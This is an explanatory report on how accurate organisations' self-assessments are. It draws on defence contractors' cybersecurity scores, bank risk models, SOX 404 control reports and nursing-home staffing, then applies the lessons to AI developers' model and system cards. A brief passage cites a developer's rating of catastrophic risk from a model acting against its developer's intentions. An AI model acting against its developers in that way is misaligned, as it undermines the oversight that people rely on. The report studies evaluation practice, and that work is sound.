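With two exceptions, a control that is only partly in place loses all its points. A company that records activity on most of its servers might sincerely count that control as done, while an assessor would deduct all the points for it. Some of the difference between a company's score and an assessor's can come from honest error, particularly if the company makes the same generous assumption about many controls.

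Two companies' scores became public because the Justice Department pursued the companies under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits false claims for government money.

| | MORSECORP | LOGZONE |
|---|---|---|
| Score the company reported | 104 (January 2021) | 110 (October 2021) |
| Score after a check | −142 (July 2022) | −170 (February 2024) |
| Who checked | Outside consultant | Government assessors |
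| Points lost in the check, out of 313 | 252 | 280 |
| Fewest controls that could account for the loss, out of 110 | 51 | 56 |
| Settlement | $4.6 million | $507,144 |

The second-to-last row assumes that every missing control carried the maximum deduction of 5 points. The real numbers of missing controls were probably higher, since many controls carry a deduction of only 1 or 3 points.

### MORSECORP

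MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, but the company left 104 in the government's system until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it about its cybersecurity. The company's head of security had brought a whistleblower suit, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

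According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company accepted responsibility for these facts as part of the settlement. It also admitted that it had not fully implemented all the required controls until February 2023. For more than four years, it had used another company to host its email without ensuring that the host met the government's security requirements. It did not have a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it reported a score of 104. The whistleblower received $851,000 of the settlement.

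The original score could have been a mistake, even a very large one. It is harder to explain why the company left it uncorrected for eleven months after the consultant's warning. The company had a specific figure from someone it had reason to believe, but correcting the score would have meant telling a customer that the company had not met the terms of its contracts.

### LOGZONE

LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company, received about $682,000 up to March 2025 for managing inventory and facilities for the Navy under two contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). It gave its own cybersecurity a perfect score, but assessors from a Defense Department centre that checks contractors' cybersecurity later scored it −170. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) explains that this assessment, rather than a whistleblower, led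 to the False Claims Act investigation.

The company agreed to pay $507,144, or about three-quarters of what it had earned from the contracts. Half of the payment was restitution. Unlike MORSECORP, it did not admit liability, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes the claims as "allegations only".

The government's assessment, which Alston & Bird date to 2 February 2024, came about two years and four months after the company reported its score in October 2021. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) gives the same months but in one place says "three years later". Because controls can lapse, a low score in 2024 does not by itself prove that the 2021 score was false. But for both scores to be right, the company would have had to lose more than half of its controls between the two assessments. The Justice Department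 also alleged that the company had been missing required controls since May 2021, five months before it reported a score of 110.

The two cases show how wrong a score can be and how long it can stand. MORSECORP's stood for 18 months before the consultant contradicted it, and LOGZONE's stood for longer. The cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because contractors with accurate scores do not appear in settlement announcements. A whistleblower exposed one company and a government assessment exposed the other, and prosecutors then decided to pursue both.

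Surveys of contractors by cybersecurity consultancies do not fill this gap. Consultancies sell help with compliance, so they benefit if contractors believe most of the industry is unprepared. The survey answers are also self-assessments. They may be more candid than the scores companies send to the government, but nobody can tell without checking them.

### The suspension of outside certification

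The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 because contractors had been required to do little more than assess themselves, DefenseScoop reports. Implementation began in November 2025, and contractors that handle sensitive information were scheduled to need certification from an outside assessor starting in November 2026.

On 13 July 2026, less than four weeks after the LOGZONE settlement, the department suspended that requirement. For now, contracting officers may ask only for self-assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still have the controls. The suspension also covers the programme's highest level, where the government centre that scored LOGZONE would have done the assessments.

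The department's case was mainly about cost and speed. It called the programme "structurally incompatible" with its need to add defence suppliers quickly, according to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cite a US Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small company about $593,800. That is 87% of what LOGZONE earned from its two Navy contracts over about four years. A small firm facing that cost could reasonably decide that defence work was no longer worthwhile.

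There are good replies to this argument. The estimate is for the high end of the cost, not for a typical company. If it includes installing missing controls, much of it is money the contract already required the company to spend, and only the assessor's fee and the staff time for the assessment are added costs of being checked. A company that claims a score of 110 and spends nothing can also underbid one that has paid for all 110 controls, and this is easier when nobody verifies the claim. Announcing the MORSECORP settlement, Leah Foley, the US attorney for Massachusetts, said that contractors who follow the rules should not be at a competitive disadvantage.

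The government could also audit some companies without certifying all of them. The New South Wales audit of nine agencies cost A$237,000, or about A$26,000 each. That figure is only roughly comparable to the cost of certification, because it excludes the agencies' own staff time and the auditors checked fewer requirements. But a modest number of government-funded audits can expose large overstatements without making every small supplier pay for a certificate. How well they deter overstatement by unaudited companies depends on how many companies the government audits and the penalty for a false score.

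A task force had 60 days from the suspension, until mid-September, to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures", according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Contractors could submit their views until 14 August. On 3 September the department made the suspension binding on contracting officers, who must now remove requirements for outside assessment from contracts and calls for bids. Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, reported in *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended* (2026) that the suspension was still in place in early October.

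### Applying this evidence to AI

The audits checked different organisations in different ways, but the errors they found were mostly overstatements. This may be partly because auditors look for missing controls, so an agency that has rated itself too low gives them little to report. Even so, the false claims about plans and specific controls were real, and both well-resourced departments and small contractors made them. A buyer has good reason to expect some favourable answers on an unchecked form to be wrong, but not to assume that most are.

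Some of the ratings that agencies could not support may still have been correct, since a department can install every security update on time and keep no record of it. The New South Wales auditors reduced this problem by examining technical settings directly, but for controls such as staff training they depended more on documents and interviews. The share of controls that were actually missing is therefore probably lower than the share that agencies could not support. Unsupported ratings are still a problem for anyone who relies on them, because an organisation without records may not itself know whether it has missed an update.

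The findings apply most directly to the parts of an AI self-assessment that cover ordinary security, such as whether a developer restricts access to its model weights, requires a second proof of identity at login and records who copies files. A defence contractor would recognise these questions, and an assessor could check the answers in much the same way. An AI company has no obvious reason to answer them more accurately than a government department would.

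Standards for other AI controls are much less settled. There is no equivalent of the contractors' scored list for testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and most of the AI provisions that Schwab and colleagues counted set no pass mark. Because the criteria are so vague, honest errors are probably more common than in cybersecurity.

But vague questions also make overstatement harder to prove. Government assessors could give LOGZONE a score of −170 because each control had a definition and a point value. If a developer rates its safety testing as "embedded" and an auditor thinks "developing" would be fairer, the developer can often defend its reading of the scale. An audit of AI self-assessments might therefore find fewer false answers than the security audits did, even if the answers were less informative.

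An AI supplier filling in a procurement questionnaire has a contract at stake, as the US contractors did. The Australian agencies did not, so their results may understate how unreliable such questionnaires are.

Governments have only begun to extend the stricter security rules to AI. The 2026 policy in New South Wales requires agencies to have evidence for every mandatory requirement on the ordinary systems they own or rely on. Under the policy's advisory guidance, agencies "may apply" the same requirements to AI systems that handle government information.

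## What happened when banks, companies and care homes reported on themselves

The security audits compared organisations' answers with their documents and system settings. Researchers who study banks, company accounts and nursing homes have compared self-reports with later events, such as loan defaults, or with records kept for another purpose, such as payrolls. They have also had much more data, including more than 200,000 loan records and staffing figures from about 15,000 nursing homes, which let them measure how often self-reports were wrong and look for the conditions under which they were accurate.

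Bank regulation is the closest parallel to frontier AI safety. A large bank builds a model to estimate how risky its own loans are, and the estimate determines how strictly regulators treat the bank. Under a frontier safety framework, an AI company's judgment of its own AI model determines which safeguards that model needs. In both cases, the organisation that knows most about the risk benefits from a low estimate of it.

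### German banks and the risk of default

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb the losses when borrowers default. A bank that needs less capital can lend more or earn its shareholders a higher return on their investment.

In 2007, Germany introduced Basel II, an international set of rules that let banks choose between two ways of calculating how much capital they needed. The standard approach set one flat rate for almost all unsecured lending to companies. Under the model-based approach, a bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed.

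In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the German central bank's loan records to study how accurate these estimates were. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample chose the model-based approach, but they were the largest and made about half of the loans. These banks had to switch one portfolio at a time because the supervisor had to approve each risk model first. For several years, a bank therefore reported estimates both for loans where they determined its capital requirement and for loans where they had no effect on it.

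Suppose a manufacturer has borrowed from two of these banks, and only the first has switched the portfolio that contains its loan. Both banks estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default within a year, but only the first can hold less capital if its estimate is low. Behn and colleagues compared pairs like this and found that, for the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't.

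At the median estimate of 0.38%, a bank needed about €519,000 of capital for an unsecured loan of €10 million. If that estimate was 22% to 29% too low, the bank should have held between €585,000 and €609,000.

The banks' estimates for the two groups of loans could also be compared with how many borrowers went on to default.

| | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate determined capital |
|---|---|---|
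| Average estimated chance of default within a year | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual yearly default rate, 2008–2012 | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

When the estimates did not affect the banks' capital requirements, they closely matched the default rate in 2008 and were slightly too high in the following years. When they did affect capital requirements, they were too low in all five years. The same 45 banks produced both sets of estimates, so lack of skill does not explain the difference. The models behind the low estimates were slightly better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, which is possible because a model can rank borrowers roughly correctly and still understate the risk of all of them.

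The interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the risk. Lenders normally charge more for riskier loans, and these banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer. This evidence is less complete than the rest because Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayment records and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

Underreporting was worst where it saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small reduction in the estimate saves much more capital on a safe loan than on a risky one. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four groups of equal size by their estimated risk:

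| Estimated chance of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required if based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all four groups, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the calculation had used actual defaults. Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower risk for the same firm than banks with plenty.

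Behn and colleagues stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. The banks did not noticeably lower their estimates for existing loans when they switched a portfolio, a change the supervisor would probably have noticed. The problem was mainly in new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. One possible reason is that the models used some subjective information, such as the quality of a firm's management, and loan officers had less reason to record bad impressions once these raised the bank's capital requirement.

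An AI developer's staff have at least as much room for judgment. They choose which tests to run, how hard to try to bring out a dangerous capability, and what to do with ambiguous results. If they resolve each doubt in the company's favour, the final assessment can greatly understate the risk even if nobody knowingly writes anything false.

The banks' low estimates may also have a more innocent explanation. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic estimate may offer the best terms and win the loan. The central bank's records would then contain mostly optimistic estimates, even if every bank was sincere. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened to some extent, but a bank that sincerely thought its borrowers were safer would probably not charge them more. The same selection could happen among AI developers, since the company least worried about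 a risk is likely to release its model first.

Supervisors had approved all of these risk models, and banks had to validate them every year. But the supervisors checked hundreds of models one at a time, which gave them too little data on each to prove a bias, and they did not see the interest rates. An outside reviewer of an AI developer could look for an equivalent of the interest rate, meaning a decision that would cost the company money if its published assessment were right. If a company calls a model low-risk but spends heavily to restrict its own employees' use of it, the reviewer should ask why.

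### Trading losses and the financial crisis

Large banks also estimate how much they could lose by trading shares, bonds and other assets. The usual measure, value at risk, is the amount that a bank expects its losses to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators use this figure to set capital requirements, and they can check it by counting the days when the bank lost more, called exceptions. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

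Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks overstated their risk in calm periods and badly understated it in the crisis. They averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that. The average for the whole period was 0.54, which on its own would suggest that the banks reported their risk accurately.

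The crisis surprised many people, so the rise could have been an honest error. To test this, Begley and colleagues measured how each bank's exceptions changed when it ran short of capital, after allowing for conditions that affected all the banks that quarter. A typical fall in a bank's capital (one standard deviation) led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the overall average. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall was associated with 4.35 more, so the estimates were least reliable during the crisis, when regulators most needed them.

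Still, a bank badly prepared for the crisis could have both lost capital and had a poor risk model. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out using the way regulators respond to exceptions. Up to four in a year have no consequences, but a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with few exceptions therefore has a reason to report cautiously and stay below the limit, while one that expects to pass it anyway has less reason to avoid another. Banks on course to pass the limit averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those on course to stay below it.

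The difference is large, but it comes from only 24 quarterly observations of banks on course for the middle penalty band. A bank with several recent exceptions may also have a worse model than a bank with none. Comparing only banks near the limit helps address this concern, and a gap of 2.48 to 0.50 remained, but that comparison uses even fewer observations. The link between low capital and underreporting is better supported than the effect of the limit.

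### Different banks rating the same loan

In the United States, several banks often share a large loan. Those that use or are preparing to use the model-based approach report their estimates of the loan's risk to regulators. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 of these loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, it measured how far a bank's estimate was from the median estimate of the banks that reported on it.

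Some banks consistently reported lower risk than others. One bank's estimates of the probability of default were on average 25% below the median, while another's were 69% above it. Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported a probability of default that was 0.07 percentage points lower on average, a tenth of the median estimate of 0.70%. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links disagreements of this kind to differences in banks' models and private information as well as to their incentives.

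The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so a lasting tendency for banks with little capital to be less cautious does not explain it. The pattern was weaker for borrowers listed on a stock exchange, about which outsiders have much more information. The study compared banks' estimates with one another and not with defaults, so it does not show which banks were right.

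The method could work for AI if several organisations assessed the same model for the same danger. A single risk estimate below the median would mean little, but it would be harder to explain why a developer's estimates for its own models were lower than outsiders' estimates year after year, particularly if the gap was widest on the questions where outsiders had the least information.

### Companies that reported sound financial controls

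After a series of accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires companies to report each year on whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective, and requires their auditors to assess those controls too. A company must disclose any "material weakness", the most serious kind of flaw. Many people would like AI developers to assess their own controls with a similar outside check.

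Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies that had a control weakness when they made errors in published accounts that they later had to correct. All of them should have disclosed the weakness at the time, but only 32.4% did. The rest reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors did not contradict them. The share that disclosed their weaknesses fell over time.

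Of the companies with a weakness, 67.6% reported effective controls, which is one of the two rates needed for a likelihood ratio. Even if every company with sound controls also reported effective controls, the ratio would be only about 1.5. That is close to the 1.4 for unsupported answers in the invented example about model weights, even though these companies had auditors.

The figure may be better for companies in general. A company that discovers a weakness, reports it and fixes it quickly may never need to correct its accounts, so it would not be in the sample. Rice and Weber warn that their results may not apply to weaknesses that do not lead to corrections.

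At least some of the failures were probably honest mistakes. In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors. They found that one significant reason auditors missed weaknesses was that they did not identify the controls they needed to evaluate. This could easily happen in AI, where people disagree much more about which controls matter.

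Incentives also seem to have mattered. In Rice and Weber's sample, companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditors more for non-audit services. Companies that had recently changed their managers or auditors were more likely to disclose one, perhaps because new people can report a problem without admitting that they caused it.

### Whether it pays to admit a weakness

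A company that admits a weakness might hope for more lenient treatment if something later goes wrong. Rice and Weber later tested whether such companies receive it, in a study with Biyu Wu that the American Accounting Association describes in *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010, 134 had warned investors about a weakness beforehand and 525 had not. The researchers allowed for differences such as the size of the accounting error and the stock market's reaction to the correction.

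The companies that had given a warning did no better afterwards, and usually did worse. They were about 6% more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action lawsuit. They were also 15% to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief. This is probably because managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot later claim they did not know about it.

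Other evidence is more favourable to early disclosure. According to *Material weakness disclosures and restatement announcements*, companies that disclosed a weakness on time were as likely to be sued as those that did not, but courts dismissed more of the cases against them and they paid much lower settlements. These findings do not show that companies that admit problems go on to fix them.

Investors benefit from these admissions. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017) reports research in which outside auditors' assessments of companies' controls gave early warning of corporate fraud. This fits the earlier argument that an admitted gap is more credible than a favourable answer. But if admitting a gap hurts the company, fewer companies will do it.

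### Nursing homes before and after payroll records

The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, rates nursing homes from one to five stars, partly based on how many staff they have. Until April 2018 it relied on staffing figures that the homes reported themselves. These covered a short period around each home's yearly inspection, and the government rarely audited them. The agency then switched to daily figures based on payrolls and other records that an auditor can check.

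KFF Health News reported that 7 in 10 of the more than 14,000 homes that submitted payroll records had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. That would be about half an hour less care per resident per day for a home that had reported four hours.

Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski found a similar pattern in a study of 15,399 nursing homes from April 2017 to March 2018. According to the trade publication McKnight's, in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, 70% of the homes had reported more staff under the old system than their payroll records showed. The difference was largest at for-profit homes and smallest at government-run ones.

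Medicare and the nursing home industry objected to comparing the two sets of figures because each covered a different period and counted nurses' hours differently. The objection is partly right. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski attributes the lower figures both to the switch away from self-reports and to unusually high staffing around inspections. The payroll data show that staffing rose when inspectors were due and returned to normal after they left.

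Some of the old figures may therefore have been accurate for the days they covered. They were misleading because those days were not typical. For example, staffing was about 17% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and 38% lower for registered nurses (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019, *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*).

An AI developer could mislead a customer in the same way. It might test a model with every safeguard switched on and report the results accurately, while some customers use a version with fewer safeguards. The developer could truthfully tell a customer how the safeguards performed in the test, but the customer needs to know how they perform in normal use.

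Payroll data also let the government tie a penalty to reported staffing. In 2018 Medicare announced that it would give the lowest staffing rating to homes that reported no registered nurse on at least seven days in a quarter. Afterwards, 27% fewer homes reported any such days, according to HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general. But 7% more homes reported days on which a registered nurse worked less than the required eight hours. Some homes may have done just enough to avoid the penalty, though residents are probably still better off with a nurse for a few hours than with none.

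### When self-reports were accurate, and whether AI developers are in that position

The German banks were most accurate when their answers did not affect them. AI developers are sometimes in this position, for example when engineers test an early version of a model to decide what to work on next. But when developers judge whether a nearly finished model has a dangerous capability, a "yes" could delay the release or require expensive safeguards. A regulator could ask for the early assessments as well as the final one. If the estimate of danger fell as the release date approached, the developer should be able to point to a new safeguard or test result that explains the change.

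Banks also reported more accurately when outsiders had information of their own. Behn and colleagues found less underreporting for the few German firms rated by an outside agency, which is consistent with what Plosser and Santos found for listed companies. Outsiders can also check some of AI developers' claims. Once a model is public, anyone can measure how well it writes code or how often it refuses a harmful request, so a false claim about either is risky. Outsiders have much less information about models that a company uses only internally, or about how well it protects its model weights.

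Researchers could detect the banks' errors because borrowers default fairly often. Serious AI accidents are much rarer, and developers release few models. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.06% chance that a model will cause a disaster, and the true chance is 0.53%. These are the estimated and actual default rates for the German banks' safest loans. After ten releases, there would still be a 95% chance that no disaster had happened, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from a good record about whether the estimate was right. Regulators can check a claim such as "our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons" much faster, because they can test it thousands of times.

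Payroll records made the nursing homes' figures more accurate because the homes already needed them to pay their staff, and falsifying them would have been harder than writing a higher number on a form. AI developers have similar records, including access logs, computing bills and reports of security incidents. These can show who copied a model's weights or whether a test took place before release, but not whether the test was good enough to find a dangerous capability.

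Supervisors had approved the banks' models and auditors had assessed the companies' controls, but this did not guarantee accuracy. Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude in *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025) that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits how far banks can use their discretion. They also see advantages in simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which does not depend on the bank's own estimate of risk.

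A comparable AI rule could base a developer's duties on how much computing power it used to train a model. Regulators could check this more easily than a judgment about danger, but it would be a much cruder measure. Banking rules before Basel II were similarly crude. They put loans into broad categories with a fixed capital requirement for each, which gave banks a reason to choose the riskiest loans in each category, because these earned more and needed no extra capital. A computing limit would give AI developers a similar reason to make their models as capable as possible while staying just below it.

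## How to read a model card or system card

Most people outside an AI company judge a model's safety from what the company publishes. A model card can be a single paragraph on a download page, while a leading company's system card can run to hundreds of pages. Readers usually can't repeat the tests in either, but they can identify which claims have evidence, what kind of evidence it is, and which questions the developer has left open.

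### Sorting the claims

A reader should start by listing the claims that matter for their decision. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes needs to know about accuracy and privacy, and can skip the results on programming.

The next step is to mark each claim as a description, a measurement or a judgment. A description is a fact about the model or what the developer did, such as "an outside group tested the model before release". A measurement is a test result, such as "the model answered 59% of the questions correctly". A judgment is a conclusion drawn from the evidence, such as "the risk is low".

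Marking each claim as a description, a measurement or a judgment helps the reader see what evidence to look for. Records or a named third party can confirm a description. A measurement means little without the number of questions, the test settings and something to compare the score with. A judgment needs reasons, and ideally a statement of what result would have changed it. Marking the claims also makes gaps easier to spot. For example, "We tested the model thoroughly and consider it safe for medical use" contains a description and a judgment, but no measurement to connect them.

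In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic makes all three kinds of claim within a few lines of the summary:

| Claim | Type | What to look for next |
|---|---|---|
| METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran external tests, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment | Description, plus a judgment ("consistent") | METR's own account, the access it had and the version it tested |
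| Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests in the card | Measurement | The exceptions, the settings for each model, and any tests that Anthropic ran but left out |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions is "low rather than very low" | Judgment | What "low" means, and what evidence would have raised the rating further |

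Anthropic says it gave the last rating because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The rating is more believable because it is unfavourable, but it also affects how to read Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. That card's argument relied partly on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had assessed as very low. When one assessment depends on another like this, the reader should check whether the developer still holds the earlier one.

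The last step is to look for what is missing. Readers can do this by comparing the card with the developer's previous card, a competitor's card, and the developer's frontier safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the developer has promised to test for. If a test appears in one of these but not in the new card, readers should ask why.

### What most model cards leave out

Researchers have measured how complete model cards are, mostly on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied 74,970 models that were on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a card, but these accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers used software to look for keywords that indicated each section of a card:

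| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to explain how they built a model than how well it worked or where it failed. A completed section did not always mean that the developer had thought about the subject, since about 85% of the environmental impact sections appeared to come from tools that write part of the card automatically.

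Text about risks was often copied too. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 Hugging Face cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. In 96% of those, the risk text was identical to text in an initial set of 2,672 cards, so about one card in 170 had risk text of its own. Copied text can still be true, since a model adapted from another may inherit its biases, but it isn't evidence that anyone tested the adapted model.

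Cards have since become more common. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% of the models on Hugging Face had one, with a median length of about 238 words. The newest study of safety content, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers only the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% of the 500 had safety-specific fields.

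The rise from 14% to 75% does not show that developers have become five times as forthcoming. Popular models already had fuller cards in 2022, and Chae and colleagues searched for a long list of safety keywords. This is a generous test, since a card can contain the word "cybersecurity" without reporting any cybersecurity tests. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no test method or examples of failure.

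A model's popularity and the length of its card are poor guides to how much the card contains about safety. Within the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found that the number of governance terms in a card was almost unrelated to the model's downloads and more closely related to who had developed it. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and links. Those features make a model easier to use, so a long card may reflect good installation instructions rather than careful safety testing.

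### What leading companies disclose

Large AI companies publish far more than the typical Hugging Face user, and researchers have scored them in more detail. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses in enough detail, ranging from where it got its training data to how it enforces its usage policy. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

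The fall is partly due to changes to the index. The team scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores, and revised the 100 items. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team also set stricter standards for several items. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

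The most useful finding for readers of system cards is that companies published many test results but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the skill being tested, so the missing disclosure casts doubt on impressive scores.

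*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares how thoroughly developers and outsiders report evaluations on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. On each topic, a report or source scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

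Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by topic, so a paper on bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias. Developers' reports entered because a model had been released, whether or not the reports covered any of the seven topics. The comparison is good evidence that developers' reports are a poor place to learn about social impacts, but weaker evidence that outsiders report more carefully when both evaluate the same thing.

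A narrower comparison avoids some of this problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled more than 100,000 test results and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat it, such as the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. In the 180 cases where both the developer and a third party had reported a score for the same model on the same test, third parties supplied 16.6% of the settings on average, and developers supplied none. Testing software can record settings automatically, which may have helped the third parties, but developers could use the same software.

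All of these scores measure disclosure, and a company can disclose something that is wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 specified which questions from the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning test the company had used in training. Anthropic then corrected this to say that the training data had included public test questions as well as public training questions. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test questions with scores on a separate set it had not trained on. Until the correction, a reader scoring the card for openness would have given credit for a false statement. Conversely, a developer that accurately reports never having tested for bias would get a low score.

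Disclosure is still valuable because others can check specific claims. For example, a list of the training data is much easier to disprove than the statement "We avoided training on test data."

### How accurate results can mislead

A developer can report every number correctly and still give a false impression through its choice of test conditions. The developer benefits from a high score when it wants to show customers how capable its model is, but from a low score when it tests for a dangerous capability, so which conditions are favourable depends on the purpose of the test.

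A developer can get a low score on a dangerous task by giving the model few attempts, poor instructions or no tools, or by testing it only with safeguards switched on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that testing only with safeguards on may make a model look less dangerous than it will be once users find a way around them. A reader needs results with safeguards on to see how the product behaves today, and results with them off to see what an attacker could gain by defeating them.

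Missing comparisons make a score hard to interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved, but not how worrying its scores were. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on three tests and about the same on the other three. One of the comparisons was imperfect because the humans had taken a harder version of the test.

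The version of a test can also hide a difference in ability, so equal scores don't prove that two models are equally capable. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of practical virology, the same as its earlier o1 model. The test asked for one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may not have been able to detect the improvement. This isn't evidence of concealment, because OpenAI had stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

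Unreported attempts are harder to spot. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which companies improved their results on general capability tests by testing several variants of a model, and warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing. Choosing among repeated runs can change the reported score substantially even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the developer runs the test ten times. If the runs are independent, the best score will average about 58 and the worst about 42. A developer could truthfully publish either one, so the reader needs to know how many runs there were and whether the score is an average.

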